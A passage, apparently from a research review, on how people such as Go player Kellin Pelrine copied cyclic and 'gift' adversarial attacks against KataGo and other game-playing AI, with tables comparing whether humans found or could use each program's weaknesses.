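The professionals who faced ROA-Star had to find its weaknesses themselves, whereas Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert, had learned the cyclic attack from a trained attacker's game records. Wang and colleagues report that he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the KGS Go server. In another game, he beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which players normally give to much weaker opponents.

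The attack takes many moves. In one game against the KGS bot, Pelrine had the frame of the loop in place by move 41 and had loosely surrounded the loop by move 133, but he did not capture it until about move 237.

Pelrine later tried to copy attacks on programs with defences. Tseng and colleagues describe how he studied the attackers' games beforehand and then played without help from a computer:

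| Attack | Program | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclic, with a complicated double cut | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Cyclic, with a very large loop | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Gift of two stones | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift of two stones | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Lost every attempt |
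| Cyclic | Transformer network | 65,536 | Won, and found this attack the easiest |

KataGo's extra training against cyclic positions therefore made some attacks harder, but not impossible, for a person to use.

A trained attacker's success rate does not reliably show how easily people can copy it. The gift attacker won most of its games at 512 visits, but Pelrine could not win at all at that setting. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the gift attack requires a very fine balance, because KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it but not search far enough to find the harm that soon follows. Other parts of the board must therefore look worth searching, but not so valuable that KataGo plays there instead. The trained attacker can probably control this balance more precisely than a person can.

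In a cyclic attack, KataGo's decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, so a person has much more room for error. Pelrine also used a trick that the trained attacker did not. In the win that took more than 20 attempts, his final threat against the loop looked like a natural move with another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search for the danger.

Online players have also gone beyond copying and found new arrangements of the loop. A league that covers only the exact attacks its exploiters discover could therefore lose to people who understand the general idea and vary it.

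### One program, three kinds of opponent

The effect of knowledge is clearer in the results of Tseng and colleagues' transformer program than in a comparison between games, because the program faced several kinds of human opponent at the same search setting. It played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, mostly against people, and reached ninth place on the server. Its account identified it as a bot, and it usually gave human opponents one to six extra stones.

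Tseng and colleagues then paid two professionals to play the program. It beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li. Li won the first with the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence that the program misplayed. KataGo had the same weakness early on, until the project added positions from the sequence to its training. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game, and the program won. Finally, Pelrine beat it with a cyclic attack.

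The ranking and the professional games show that the program was strong, but they would have been a bad basis for predicting its results against Pelrine. He did not need to be stronger than the professionals, because he knew where to attack. AlphaStar's ladder rating has the same limitation, although nobody gave its opponents an attack to copy.

### Finding a weakness and using it

These cases distinguish whether people can find a weakness unaided from whether they can use it once someone has shown it to them.

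| Weakness | Did people find it without a trained attacker? | Could people use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar's play against the cannon rush | Yes, in ordinary games | Yes, but how reliably is unknown |
| The transformer's play in the Flying Dagger opening | Yes, it was part of human opening play | Yes, in the game where Li played it |
| KataGo's play against cyclic attacks | No known case | Yes, very reliably |
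| KataGo's play against new arrangements of the loop | Yes, once the general idea was known | Yes |
| KataGo's play against the gift attack | No, a trained attacker found it | Only when KataGo barely searched |

Go is the clearest example of people being able to use a weakness they had not found themselves. In StarCraft, people beat AlphaStar with a strategy they already knew, and the people who beat league-trained agents in Street Fighter also used simple tactics. The Dota 2 and Capture the Flag tests only measured whether people could find weaknesses, so they don't show whether those players could have copied an attack that a machine had found.

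One likely reason for the difference is how quickly a player learns whether an idea works. A cannon rush succeeds or fails within minutes, but a cyclic attack can take 200 moves. A player who judged the attack by KataGo's estimate of who is winning would probably give up halfway through.

The plan also looks bad by normal standards, so players have little reason to try it unless they already suspect that KataGo cannot detect the danger.

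People might still have found the attack if they had looked for weaknesses in KataGo instead of mostly practising with it. For example, a hundred strong players might have found it by testing odd shapes for a few months. Nobody can test this fairly now, because the idea is widely known.

For AlphaStar, the reverse experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train new attackers against the finished agent and give professionals the recordings to study. AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play, so both they and its ladder opponents could have missed a weakness like KataGo's, which depends on a plan that people had no reason to try.
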